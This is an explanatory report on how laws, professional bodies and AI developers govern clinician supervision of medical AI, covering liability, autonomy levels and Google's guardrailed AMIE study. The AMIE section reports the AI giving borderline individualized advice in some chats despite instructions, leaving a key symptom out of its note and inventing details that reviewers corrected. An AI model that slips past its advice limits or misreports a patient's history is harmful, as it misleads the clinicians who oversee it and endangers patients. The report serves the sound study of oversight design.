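# Clinician Supervision of AI Systems in Patient Care and Medical Training

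## What laws, professional bodies and AI developers require, and who is liable

No general statute in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom sets out which medical decisions a human must make. Requirements for human involvement come from several bodies of rules, most of them older than current AI systems, and they fit together badly. Licensing law restricts who may practice medicine, and device law governs what a manufacturer may sell. A handful of newer U.S. state laws cover particular uses of AI, and the companies that supply the models add contract terms. Malpractice law also applies once a patient has been harmed.

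Licensing is still the main legal limit on AI practicing medicine. Every US state requires a license to diagnose and treat patients, and the system assumes that the holder is a person. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, has made that assumption explicit policy. Its *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers the title question with "Not AI." Some lawmakers want to loosen this restriction. A resolution that members put to the AMA in 2026 mentions H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a House bill that would let AI prescribe drugs if the Food and Drug Administration has approved the AI. The resolution also mentions Utah, which waived some of its rules for a pilot by the company Doctronic.

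### The FDA's independent-review test

The FDA regulates products and leaves the practice of medicine to the states. It decides whether software is a medical device, a status that brings regulatory duties for the manufacturer. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some clinical decision support (software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a patient's care) from the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets that exclusion. The final text is dated January 29, 2026, and replaces a version the FDA issued on January 6, so a compliance memo written in mid-January may rely on the earlier version.

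Software is exempt from FDA device regulation only if it meets four conditions. It must not analyze medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, whether about the patient or general. It must support or advise a health professional on prevention, diagnosis or treatment. It must also enable that professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations" (statutory wording quoted by the law firm Hooper Lundy), so that the professional does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Cooley, calls software that the FDA regulates "device" software and the rest "non-device" software.

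This test concerns what the manufacturer intends and what the software shows. It does not require doctors, or anyone else, to carry out the review. If a hospital installed an exempt product and its doctors accepted every recommendation without opening the explanation, nothing in the test's wording would make the product a device for that reason. But exemption also removes the FDA's own scrutiny, so the clinician's review is one of the few checks left.

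Someone choosing a product can use the guidance's list of what a manufacturer should disclose. According to the law firm Frier Levitt's summary, the software or its labeling should identify the intended use, the patient population, and the required inputs, and explain in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. If a vendor cannot supply this information, the overseeing clinician has little to review. Even complete disclosure may not be enough for a large language model, because an explanation of how a company validated the model does not show why it recommended a particular drug for a particular patient.

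The January revision made two changes that affect supervision. Under the old guidance, software had to offer a list of options to be exempt from device requirements. One change is that the FDA now says it will not enforce those requirements against software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. That is sensible up to a point, but the clinician then only has to agree to a recommendation rather than choose from a list.

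The other change concerns urgent decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA moved time pressure into the independent-review test, because a clinician who must act at once might not have time to review anything. Covington's lawyers think the agency's overall approach is unchanged and note that it still has not defined "time-critical." A commentary in the National Law Review adds that the FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and that at least one passage of the old approach remains in the new text, perhaps by oversight. The FDA is right to doubt the value of human review when clinicians have the least time for it, but a manufacturer of a warning system for sudden deterioration still cannot tell from the guidance how many minutes are enough.

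The exclusion covers only software for health professionals. A chatbot that gives individualized medical advice to a patient does not qualify, and Covington notes that the 2026 guidance does not address consumer tools. The FDA refers makers of such tools to its existing digital health policies, which still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. The rules may change again. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reported in November that the agency was weighing whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring requirements that are not based on a product's actual risk.

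### State laws that reserve a decision

Three state laws go further than the FDA and tell a licensed person to do something.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows health insurers to use AI when reviewing requests for treatment, but the software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue may make that decision. The software's output must also be based on the individual patient's history and circumstances, not on group data alone. The AMA wants similar rules more widely, and its 2026 recommendations include having physicians "with appropriate expertise" review coverage decisions, according to the urgent-care journal JUCM.

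Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, lets licensed therapists use AI for administrative and supporting work, but not to make independent therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic communication with clients. AI may propose a treatment plan only if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. This is the only one of the three laws that human review does not always satisfy, because an AI's live therapeutic conversation with a client is illegal even if a professional approves it.

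Texas has the lightest rule. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners may use AI for diagnosis within the scope of their license, but they must tell patients they are using it and review every record it creates according to Texas Medical Board standards. The statute does not specify how long or how closely they must review each record. A doctor who skims an AI-written note and signs it has arguably complied, and a regulator would struggle to prove otherwise without data on how the doctor reviewed it.

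### Europe and the United Kingdom

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the most detailed legal text on human oversight, but it does not yet bind hospitals. It requires providers of high-risk AI to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgment), interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

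Medical software counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act mainly when device law requires an outside body to assess it. This includes most diagnostic software. The Act also lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for products such as medical devices.

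Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it does not require a clinician to approve each output. A human-on-the-loop arrangement, in which a person watches and can intervene, could therefore satisfy it. Until the new dates arrive, the main limit on automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing when the effects are legal or similarly significant. Exceptions include explicit consent.

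In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 to software with a medical purpose. Like American device law, these regulations bind manufacturers and do not reserve any decisions for doctors. In September 2025, the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI. Individual doctors' duties come from the General Medical Council, which keeps the medical register. Its *Good medical practice*, in force since January 2024, requires doctors to work within their competence and to prescribe only when they know enough about the patient's health. The Council applies the same standards to AI and holds doctors responsible for the decisions they make with it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened British rules on automated decisions but kept tighter rules for significant decisions based on health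 data.

### What the American Medical Association asks for

The AMA's policies are lobbying positions, not law, though a court may consider professional standards when deciding what a reasonable doctor would have done. The group has been active in 2026 because many more physicians now use AI. In its survey that year, 81% of physicians reported using AI in their work, about double the share in 2023, according to JUCM.

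At their June meeting in Chicago, AMA delegates adopted policies that call for physician oversight wherever AI affects care or coverage, along with transparency and audits. Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026) quotes the group's chief executive, John Whyte, who said that AI "cannot replace physician judgment." The AMA also committed to working with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for citing evidence and explaining recommendations in decision-support tools. If completed, those standards would help define what the FDA means by reviewing the basis of a recommendation.

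In October, the AMA released a framework for AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps towards a goal and may take actions before a clinician has reviewed them. *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports its principle that an agent performing clinical functions must have evidence behind it and must keep performing well. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, similarly writes that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions. The AMA intends them to guide licensure and liability as well.

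This is a bigger concession than it may look, because the AMA holds that AI can never have a physician's license, yet it now describes performance-based conditions under which AI could carry out clinical functions. The framework resembles the way hospitals give new doctors independence task by task. The AMA has not settled how much evidence is enough, and the FDA's exemption test does not help because it depends more on intent and transparency than on results.

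### What the developers' terms require

Companies that supply general-purpose models write their own rules and revise them often. The rules described below come from specific dated versions, so anyone deploying a model should read the terms in their own contract.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 classes healthcare as a high-risk use. When a product built on its models gives consumers medical guidance, a qualified professional must review the content before it goes out or a decision becomes final, and the product must disclose that AI is involved. The category includes diagnosis, patient care and therapy, but not general wellness advice about things like sleep and exercise. The requirements do not cover tools sold to hospitals for doctors to use, presumably because a professional is already involved.

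OpenAI's policy of October 2025 forbids using its services for tailored advice that requires a license, including medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional." The policy does not define appropriate involvement, so it could be read strictly, as requiring a doctor to approve each answer, or loosely, as requiring only that a doctor help write the AI's instructions and review a sample of conversations once a week.

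Google's narrower prohibited-use policy of December 2024 bars automated decisions made "without human supervision" that materially harm a person's rights in healthcare and other high-risk fields. It does not require the human supervisor to have a clinical license. But Google's 2025 terms for outside developers who build on its Gemini models prohibited any use in clinical practice or for medical advice.

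A patient is not a party to any of these contracts and may have no way to enforce them. But if a hospital drops the professional review that a supplier's terms require and a patient is then injured, the supplier can argue that the hospital misused the product.

### Who can be sued

If a clinician accepts a wrong AI output and the patient is harmed, the usual claim is negligence, meaning that the clinician fell below the standard of a reasonable clinician in the same position and that this caused the injury. It is not a defense in itself that software suggested the decision. The patient can also sue the clinician's employer, which is liable for its staff's negligence, and may sue the hospital for choosing or monitoring the tool carelessly.

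A claim against the developer is harder to win. American courts have not agreed on when software counts as a product under product liability law. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the maker of a prescription drug or medical device generally meets its duty to warn by warning the physician, and a software company can try to make the same argument. A contract can also protect the developer. In a wrongful death case that Bettelheim describes, which reached the Alabama Supreme Court, the developer of a screening tool for heart abnormalities escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

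If a clinician overrides an AI output that was correct, the developer has a good defense because its product worked, and the hospital may have one because it supplied a working tool. The clinician must show that a reasonable colleague might have disagreed with the software, while the patient's lawyer shows the jury a correct alert in the record. The clinician therefore has hardly anyone to share the blame with, unlike one who wrongly accepts an output.

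Few court trials have tested these situations, and the nearest evidence comes from experiments with mock jurors. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer gave 2,000 US adults a story in which an AI system advises a physician on treatment and the patient is harmed. They varied whether the AI recommended standard or nonstandard care, and whether the physician followed the advice. Participants judged physicians more leniently for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Physicians who rejected advice to give nonstandard care gained no comparable protection.

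*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) examined how people judge the liability of a radiologist who overrides an AI alert. About 1,300 US adults read about a radiologist whose patient sued over a missed finding, either a brain bleed or a cancer.

| What participants learned | Sided with the patient, brain bleed | Sided with the patient, cancer |
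| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about AI | 56% | 65% |
| The AI missed the finding too | 50% | 64% |
| The AI found it, the radiologist did not | 73% | 79% |

When the researchers also told participants that half of the AI's alerts were false alarms, the 73% in the brain-bleed story fell to about 49%. Participants read short descriptions online, with no expert witnesses, judge or deliberation, so the exact figures should not be applied to real trials. The direction of the effect is believable, though, and it suggests a cheap precaution for hospitals, which is to measure the tool's false-alarm rate locally and have clinicians record why they overrode it.

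At the end of October, the AMA published a framework proposing changes to who is liable when clinical AI harms patients. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reported that the framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organizations distinct responsibilities. Its premise is that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when so much of the development and deployment is outside their control. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, noted that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make the customer cover the vendor's losses.

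Two weeks later the AMA also called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient, and for laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose limitations and performance data. Where a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organization held responsible for the resulting errors. Bettelheim gives the example of a plausible treatment recommendation that is based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician may have no way to check. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do the monitoring, arguing that they cannot see how these systems work either.

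The EU's revised Product Liability Directive shifts some responsibility to manufacturers by treating software, including AI, as a product and holding them liable for defects without proof of fault. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026.

### Does the clinician in the loop shift responsibility?

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) argues that the whole arrangement passes responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. In its example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a benign cyst, but the AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the output, the patient may undergo unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the reasons, reassure the patient and justify skipping the biopsy. If the algorithm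 then turns out to be right, the patient has lost time and the doctor faces a claim for delayed diagnosis.

Judging by the mock-jury results, a doctor who trusts a sound clinical judgment over a bad alert takes a personal legal risk that a doctor who orders a needless biopsy mostly avoids. A developer that tunes its software to flag too much therefore leaves patients to bear the consequences of false alarms and clinicians to make the awkward decision of whether to override an alert.

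The paper argues more broadly that the model depends on clinicians being able to care for patients and reliably catch the errors of opaque systems at the same time, when many are already at the limit of their attention. It adds that the phrase "clinician in the loop" covers quite different products. Radiology software goes through device regulation, while hospitals often build emergency-department risk scores themselves and primary care often uses general-purpose chatbots, both frequently without any regulation. *Clinician in the AI Loop*, a commentary by the consultancy Hardian Health, is blunter, calling the reviewing clinician a crutch that lets manufacturers shift risk onto users.

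The FDA's exemption test requires only that review be possible, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to override the system. Toro-Tobon and colleagues therefore overstate the rules when they write that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The weaker rules help their case, though, because a manufacturer can point to a reviewer without anyone having to establish that the review happens.

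The best argument for holding a named physician responsible is that patients need one person who answers for their care. If the developer, hospital, insurer and doctor share responsibility, an injured patient may face four defendants who blame one another. A named physician has examined the patient, can be asked to explain decisions, and has a reason to check the AI's output because their license is at risk. The AMA takes roughly this view. *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine*, which describes a framework the AMA developed with the Digital Medicine Society, lists human connection and clinical judgment among five lasting responsibilities of physicians. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) reports that the AMA insists doctors remain central to care. The AMA represents doctors and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion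 may still be right.

The reply works only if accountability leads to better checking, and a reason to check does little for a clinician who is unable to. According to a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, summarized in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. The hospital controls most of these and the developer controls some. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI alone can outperform doctors using the same AI. The article concedes that such tasks are only part of clinical work, but where the finding holds, the accountable person may be making the decision worse.

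The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. A patient can have a single doctor to turn to while compensation comes from whoever could have prevented the error, much as an employer pays for its staff's negligence today. That would keep what is valuable in the reply and address most of the BMJ complaint.

The AMA's proposed shield moves in that direction but leaves a large gap. It would protect physicians who use a product as intended. Software that relies on the FDA's exemption is intended for clinicians who can review the basis of each recommendation and do not rely primarily on the software. A manufacturer would argue that a physician who approved an output without that review had not used the product as intended, and the court would again have to consider whether the physician had the time and information to do the review.

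## Choosing how much supervision each task needs

Even when the law requires a clinician's review, it rarely specifies how close the review must be, so the hospital or practice that installs the system mostly decides. Setting one level of supervision for a whole product works badly because a single assistant built into the patient record may draft notes, answer messages and queue prescription renewals, and those actions can go wrong in very different ways.

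A better procedure starts with a list of every action the product can take. For each action, the people responsible establish who decides whether it goes ahead, work through six questions about what could go wrong, and set the maximum independence they will allow. They then record the permission with a named owner and an expiry date. Hospitals have had little guidance on this. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how oversight should scale with autonomy.

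### Five levels of clinical autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, proposes a five-level scale. It suits this procedure because it classifies a task together with a particular action in the hospital's workflow. The level depends mainly on whether the AI can execute the action and whether a person must authorize it in each case. The examples below use the same hypothetical patient with high blood pressure.

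| Level | What the AI does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A0, informational support | Finds or summarizes information | Lists the past year's readings |
| A1, advisory support | Recommends, and leaves any action to a clinician | Suggests a higher dose |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Prepares an action that runs once a clinician approves it | Fills in the order for the higher dose and waits for a signature |
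| A3, bounded delegated action | Acts alone within fixed limits | Renews the current dose if readings and blood tests are in range |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Manages care over time and adjusts the plan | Raises or lowers the dose over several months |

A2, which is what people usually mean by "human-in-the-loop", requires a person to approve each output before it takes effect. Utah's prescription-renewal pilot is an example of A3. A4 is mostly a goal so far. *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US research agency ARPA-H chose teams for ADVOCATE, a three-year program to build an autonomous agent that gives heart patients specialty care around the clock.

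Liu and Liu call the step from A1 to A2 the action-enablement boundary. A clinician decides at both levels, but at A1 a doctor who follows the advice has to open the order form, pick the drug and enter the dose. At A2 the form is already filled in and one click sends it. The doctor loses the small checks that come with filling it in, and the order may contain mistakes in details the recommendation didn't cover, such as the quantity. Liu and Liu therefore want the authorization to be explicit, informed and specific to the case, so ticking forty renewals and approving them together would not qualify.

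At the delegation boundary, between A2 and A3, the system gains permission to act without anyone authorizing that case at the time. Clinicians can still set limits beforehand and check the action after it takes effect. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* also treats the move from advice to delegated execution as the critical one. Beyond this boundary, safety depends on how long an error goes unnoticed. Even administrative work can be unsafe. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* gives the example of an agent that requests an insurer's approval for treatment. The agent interprets the record, matches it to the insurer's criteria and submits the result, so any mistake is in another organization's system before a clinician looks.

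A hospital can cross the delegation boundary without noticing. Utah's draft law of November 24, which Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes, names five things that do not count as meaningful review:

- spot checks on some of the outputs
- checking after the output has reached the patient
- making sure that the software worked or the paperwork is filled in, and nothing more
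- a default under which the clinician's silence counts as approval
- review by someone who is overloaded, rushed or missing the facts needed to judge the case

The draft may change before the 2027 session, but any hospital can use the list now. For example, a system that sends a reply after ten minutes unless the doctor objects operates at A3, even if the vendor describes it differently.

### Writing the permission down

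Liu and Liu adapt two documents for this. The first, an automation scope of practice, records what the AI may do and under which conditions. It is named after the rules that define what a nurse practitioner or other professional may do.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) shows what such a record might contain for an agent that coordinates hospital discharges. The agent may read the chart, compare medication lists and look up scheduling by itself. When it finds a medication discrepancy, it may only flag the problem and draft something for a person. It must stop if chart data stay missing for two hours, a system is down or a clinician overrides it. If it exceeds its time limit, it hands the case to the on-call clinician. A new version of the model must pass the escalation tests again and get clinical sign-off. *The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026), a guide for cybersecurity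 teams, adds an expiry date to each permission so that someone has to review it again.

Many hospitals would first have to find out which AI systems are in use before deciding how much supervision each task needs. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for the security company Imprivata, in which 72% said people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department.

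The second document, the autonomy safety case, justifies the permission. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power have long written safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Liu and Liu's version bases the AI's authority on evidence from the place where it works and lists the remaining risks. If something the argument relies on fails, such as the feed of laboratory results, the system must withhold the action, drop to a lower level or stop.

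Good results at A1 are weak evidence that a system will do well at A3, because doctors may have been quietly correcting its errors. Liu and Liu say that A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task, rather than a step toward a higher one. Their proposal still needs testing to show whether two hospital committees would assign the same task to the same level, and whether the paperwork improves care.

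### Six questions that settle the level

1. How bad would an error be? The worst plausible error matters more than the typical one. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* compares an internal administrative summary with an explanation that patients read before consenting to a trial. An AI might write both with equal independence, but a mistake in the second does far more damage.
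2. Can someone undo it before it causes harm? Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, write about AI that moves equipment or patients, but their test works for software too. Someone must be able to detect the failure, interrupt it, and reverse it or treat its effects, and the possible damage must have a limit.
3. Does the AI see the data on which the decision depends? The record may lack a blood test from another hospital, and it seldom conveys how ill the patient looks.
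4. Could a reviewer detect the error from what is on the screen? Clinicians often miss flaws in AI models even with tools meant to expose them, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).
5. How many cases are there? Suppose a hospital writes 200,000 notes a year. A serious error in one per thousand means 200 bad notes, and one minute of review for each note takes more than 3,300 hours.
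6. What happens to the patient if no clinician is available? The fair comparison is with the delay or missed treatment that this patient would actually face.

The answers do not add up to a score, because some outweigh others. If an error could kill a patient and nobody could reverse it, a clinician should decide first, however long the queue is. Missing data usually rule out A3. They also undermine A2 unless the reviewer can get the data elsewhere, because a doctor reading the same incomplete record is likely to agree with the AI.

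If a reviewer could not detect the error, an approval step mostly adds delay. The hospital can give the reviewer more information, go back to A1, or require enough evidence to justify letting the AI act without that reviewer. Leaving the step unchanged is worse than any of these options because everyone else will assume it works.

### Four tasks

| | Visit note | Reply to a patient | Blood pressure refill | New chest pain |
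| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst plausible error | False history that later doctors trust | False reassurance | Continuing a drug that has become dangerous | Sending home a patient with a heart attack |
| Undo before harm? | Usually, until someone relies on it | Only before the patient acts on it | Often, if the supply is short | Often not |
| Does the AI see the deciding data? | What people said, but not silent findings | Only the message and the record | Yes, if tests are recent and complete | Not the patient's appearance, and early tests can be normal |
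| Could a reviewer detect the error? | Yes, soon after the visit | Yes, with the record open | Usually | Not from a summary |
| Number of cases | Every visit | High | High | Lower |
| If no clinician is available | The note waits | The patient waits or guesses | The patient may run out of tablets | The patient may die |
| Reasonable starting level | A2 | A2, perhaps A3 for scheduling | A2, or A3 within strict limits | A1 for diagnosis and discharge |

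The doctor reviewing a visit note was in the room for the visit, so A2 is unusually effective if the doctor reads the draft the same day. One interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) warned that letting AI put patient histories straight into permanent records would cause "terrible mistakes" once the numbers were large enough. Some practices will want doctors to read every line, while others will have them check allergies, medications and the plan closely and skim the rest. Where the law allows it, the second approach is probably the better use of ten minutes at the end of a clinic, when doctors are tired.

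Different kinds of replies to patients need separate decisions about supervision. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians changed AI-drafted messages. Edits about clinical interpretation took the most time per message, but scheduling edits were so frequent that they took the most time overall.

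The same finding means that doctors kept changing the scheduling replies, which is a reason not to send them automatically. If the drafts were wrong because the software had no access to the calendar, giving it that access might justify A3. Until then, sending replies automatically would deliver the mistakes to patients. The system would also need to escalate a message that asks for an appointment next week and mentions a newly swollen leg.

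Reasonable people disagree most about the refill. A cautious A3 permission might cover the same drug at the same dose when recent blood pressure, kidney and potassium results are in range and the patient is not pregnant and has no new symptoms. It might allow only a 30-day supply, so that a mistake cannot continue for a year. Any other request would go to a clinician. Supporters can argue that a busy doctor would check the same facts, often less consistently. Opponents can answer that a refill request is also a chance to learn that the patient has started fainting, which won't be in the record unless someone asks.

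The local wait for refills seems a better guide to whether to use A3 than a general principle. A clinic that answers refill requests within hours gains little from A3, while one whose patients go without tablets for two weeks could gain a lot. The resolution that members put to the AMA in 2026 proposes model legislation against using AI as a "prescriptive or care management substitute" for a physician, which would exclude A3 however good the evidence became.

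Chest pain shows why the level of supervision must be set for a specific action. Beyond the Slide's *The Future of Clinical Judgment* describes an invented but medically plausible case in which a patient's heart tracing and blood markers are still normal. The AI gives a 90% probability of anxiety and recommends discharge, and a resident approves. The patient returns in cardiac arrest. The resident's approval relied on the same early tests as the AI's recommendation.

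If an AI mistakenly tells a patient at home to call an ambulance, the result is usually a wasted trip, so a hospital could allow the AI to give this advice at A3 while forbidding it to reassure or discharge anyone. An emergency department that is already full might object to the false alarms, but a rural clinic with nobody on duty at night would probably accept them.

### The AI resident

*From digital servitude to AI residents* (Zhai, 2026), an opinion article in PLOS Digital Health, proposes an "AI Resident," an agent that prepares low-risk packages of work for a clinician to review. It is meant to remedy the loss of clinicians' attention to fragmented software and repetitive digital work, which the article calls "digital servitude." Each package follows a protocol and links its contents to their sources. Supervision is human-on-the-loop, but the system adds "cognitive friction" at high-risk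 transitions, in the form of deliberate pauses that make the clinician think before the work continues.

On Liu and Liu's scale, the agent could gather results and assemble the package at A3, while an order inside the package waits at A2. An essay on KevinMD (2026) describes a similar hypothetical system, a "digital resident" that summarizes overnight admissions and flags abnormal heart markers before the doctor arrives.

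The proposal adds friction where it is most useful, but it depends heavily on which tasks are labeled "low-risk." An overnight summary is routine work, but it can omit the one abnormal result. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills for Healthcare* (2026) sorted 557 publicly available skills, or packaged abilities, for healthcare agents. The largest group, with 110 skills, combined delegated execution with output that influences decisions. Many of these skills only produce summaries or assessments, yet they can shape what a clinician decides.

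The comparison with a resident has limits too. Zivian Health, a company that works on clinical supervision, objects that AI has neither a license nor a defined scope of practice. An automation scope of practice would define that scope. The difference in how far errors spread is harder to address, because a resident's misunderstanding affects the patients that resident sees, while a faulty AI update can repeat one mistake in every ward at once.

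### The case for less review

Reviewing AI output takes clinicians' time and makes patients wait longer. It also tires clinicians, and a doctor who has just approved sixty harmless items is less likely to notice that the next one is dangerous. For some tasks, requiring approval is hard to justify. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology* proposes letting agents monitor laboratory values, identify missing tests and organize data automatically, within limits that the institution sets.

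In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans, Porter and five colleagues (2025) extend the argument to clinical decisions. They propose letting an AI act alone on cases that meet defined criteria and assist a clinician with the rest, and they apply the idea to a tool for examining tissue samples. This could free specialists for the difficult cases. But it relies on the AI sorting cases correctly, because no specialist would see a dangerous case that the AI mistook for an easy one.

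The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, goes much further. It would require a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts AI's scope of practice, so that such rules are based on safety data rather than "professional turf wars". The group argues that telemedicine, nurse practitioners and physician assistants all advanced through supervised practice and steady improvement, and that the same approach to governance suits AI.

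Professions do protect their territory, and patients suffer when they cannot get an appointment. But a supermajority rule does not make anyone follow safety data. If monitoring found that an AI was renewing prescriptions for drugs that harmed the patients taking them, a majority of regulators could want to stop it and still lack the votes to restrict it.

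## Designing the review step

To properly review an AI's output, a clinician has to see the evidence behind it and have options other than approving it, so a review step is harder to build than an approval button. Google researchers and a network of clinics in Kenya have each tested review designs in detail, including parts that did not work.

### Guardrailed AMIE

AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's research system for medical conversations. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapted it so that the AI interviews the patient but only a physician gives advice. They call this asynchronous oversight because the physician can do the review at any time between the interview and the advice, without having to sit in on the interview.

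The adapted system, guardrailed AMIE, must not give individualized medical advice. The researchers define this as a diagnosis or a management recommendation tailored to one patient, and they count tests, referrals and lifestyle changes as management. A consultation has five steps:

1. The AI takes a general history by text chat. Before each message it updates a summary of what it knows, and it moves on once it has enough for a first list of possible diagnoses or reaches a limit on the number of turns.
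2. It asks targeted questions to separate the competing diagnoses and revises the list after each answer. The patient does not see the list.
3. It summarizes the conversation, asks the patient to correct any mistakes, takes remaining questions and explains that a physician will receive the transcript.
4. Another part of the system writes a SOAP note, a standard format with four sections: subjective (the patient's account), objective (measurements), assessment (diagnosis) and plan. It writes the factual sections first, then the diagnosis and plan, and finally a draft message to the patient.
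5. A physician reviews everything on a screen called the clinician cockpit and decides what the patient will be told.

A separate "guardrail agent" checks each message before the patient sees it. If it detects individualized advice, it rewrites the message, making at most three attempts to avoid keeping the patient waiting. The main model is already instructed not to give advice, but the researchers did not want to rely on those instructions when a worried patient keeps asking for an answer.

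Google designed the cockpit with 10 outpatient physicians, who all wanted the SOAP format and access to the whole conversation. The cockpit shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit the note and the message, then either send the message or request a follow-up consultation.

The transcript matters most for safety. In one test case, the AI left the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen out of its note and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who read only the note would have found it consistent.

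### What happened when physicians reviewed its work

The researchers tested the system on 60 invented scenarios. Patient actors played each scenario three times by text: once with guardrailed AMIE, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the human clinicians had to withhold advice, and they wrote the same documents. Experienced primary care physicians then reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had taken the history, and another group of physicians rated the results.

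| | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withheld individualized advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Top diagnosis was right | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

An automated grader scored the top diagnoses, but the physician raters also preferred AMIE's diagnoses. AMIE asked about 64% of the warning symptoms that the scenario writers considered important, while neither human group asked about much more than half.

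The 10% of chats in which AMIE gave advice were borderline, and raters judged that none definitely contained individualized advice. In one, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Three raters who labeled messages from earlier AMIE conversations agreed on 80% of them. A hospital that adopts this rule will need its own written examples of what the AI may say.

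Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full consultation by text. This comparison is rough because the consultation times come from an earlier AMIE study. Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the human clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes.

The table's last row shows that physicians' edits improved AMIE's diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), worsened it in 13 (21.7%), and made no difference to its quality in 43. Edits also tended to worsen AMIE's choice of tests, although they improved its follow-up arrangements. The independent raters thought reviewers had failed to edit the patient message appropriately in 43.3% of cases.

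Vedadi and colleagues suggest that some of the effect may be regression to the mean, since a good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. Other possible explanations are that the reviewers had no training for this task and that they also edited for purposes the ratings did not capture well, such as shortening the text, preparing it for billing or adding a warning about when to seek urgent care. The reviewers did consistently correct details that the AI had made up.

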